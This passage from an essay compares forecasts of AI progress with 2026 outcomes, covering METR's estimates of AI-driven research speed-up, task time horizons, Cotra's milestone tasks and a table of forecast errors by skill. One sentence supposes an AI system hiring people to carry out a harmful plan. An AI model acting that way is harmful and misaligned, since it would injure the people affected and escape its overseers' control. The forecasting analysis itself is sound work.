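The methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The February date is especially sensitive to METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures progressed fast enough to qualify, so the method is based on the most extreme ones. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

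METR would not be surprised if the true pace at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If it were 1.3 times, the same calculation would give an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2, and the forecasters would have had little reason to change their minds. If it were 3 times, the speed-up would be 2.6, and their new dates might still be too late.

METR's report did not surprise everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thinks people who made large changes to their forecasts should have made them sooner. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

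A year earlier, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) described having found good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours by August. The actual figure was between two and four hours, depending on the version of METR's tests, and models passed eight hours about six months later. After taking seriously a date that was too early, Greenblatt gave a forecast that now looks too low.

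### METR's poll and a child's birthday party

METR's own staff also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest published 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, they gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 (12 respondents) and 29% that it would pass 32 hours (10 respondents). These answers implied a median forecast of slightly more than 20 hours. The forecasts assumed that METR would still be publishing a comparable measure, though the staff thought there was a substantial chance that it wouldn't.

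The horizon passed the 16-hour mark first, in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks, which put recent models at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, according to Faisal. The horizon had therefore passed both marks before the end of the year.

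The 32-hour result is less certain. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error in the human times could inflate the horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the 40-hour estimate is too high by that much, the true horizon is about 17 hours, which is above 16 but well short of 32. If the published figures are right, models passed the staff's median forecast of about 20 hours between May and November, so the forecast was one to seven months too late.

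In January 2026, Cotra made forecasts in five areas, including some outside software. For each area, Cotra chose an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how the forecasts stood on August 13.

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |
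| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple story game with two hours of play: probably done | Make a very good one with much more play: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Organizing | Plan a birthday party for 20 or so guests: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

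Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. It had managed about four by mid-August. Cotra judges that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, mainly because of mathematics.

AI's ability to organize events was only roughly on schedule, although the separate parts, such as writing invitations and tracking replies, look easy for a model. Cotra thinks poor reliability and judgment would cause serious trouble on a project as large as a wedding. An AI system that hired people to carry out a harmful plan would face many of the same difficulties, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that it could do this soon after passing hard math tests.

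### Errors by skill

The table sorts the forecasts in this section by skill. It leaves out those about revenue and public concern, and the 2027 milestones, whose dates haven't arrived.

| Skill | Too late | About right | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams and mathematics | MATH and MMLU in two contests, QuALITY, olympiad gold, Cotra's mathematics tasks | FrontierMath | None |
| Software and AI research | METR's staff poll, August 2026 forecasts of the speed-up from AI | RE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified, in the survey and in AI 2027 |
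| Computer use and organizing | OSWorld | Cotra's organizing tasks so far | None |
| Cyberattack | Cybench | OpenAI's risk level | None |
| Biology | Virology test, OpenAI's risk level | None | Novices in the laboratory |
| Persuasion | None | None | None |

Forecasts more often predicted progress too late than too early, but most of the late ones were about tests. Only the laboratory trial measured how well people did a dangerous kind of work with AI, and forecasts for it predicted progress too early. No forecasting contest produced a usable result for persuasion, and none had a separate question about robots.

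These forecasts also amount to only a few independent tests, because MATH and MMLU appear in both early contests and a single advance, such as reasoning models, can make many forecasts too late at once.

The choice of questions also biases the record. A contest needs questions with clear answers, and tasks that are easy to specify are easier to train AI on. Cotra acknowledges that this affected the choice of milestones for 2026. The record mostly leaves out skills that are hard to score, such as managing a group of people for months, and forecasts may predict those skills too early.

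Checking long-range forecasts before their dates have passed also makes them look later than they were overall. A forecast of 2035 is shown to be too late if the capability arrives next year, but nobody can show it was too early until 2035 has passed. The 2025 biology study asked about 13 capabilities, and most experts expected them between 2030 and 2040. Models have reached one and probably a second, so those two forecasts count as too late, while the others can't yet count as too early. One-year forecasts don't have this problem. In the AI Digest survey, where every benchmark question came due after a year, the five forecasts were off by less than a year, and one was too early.
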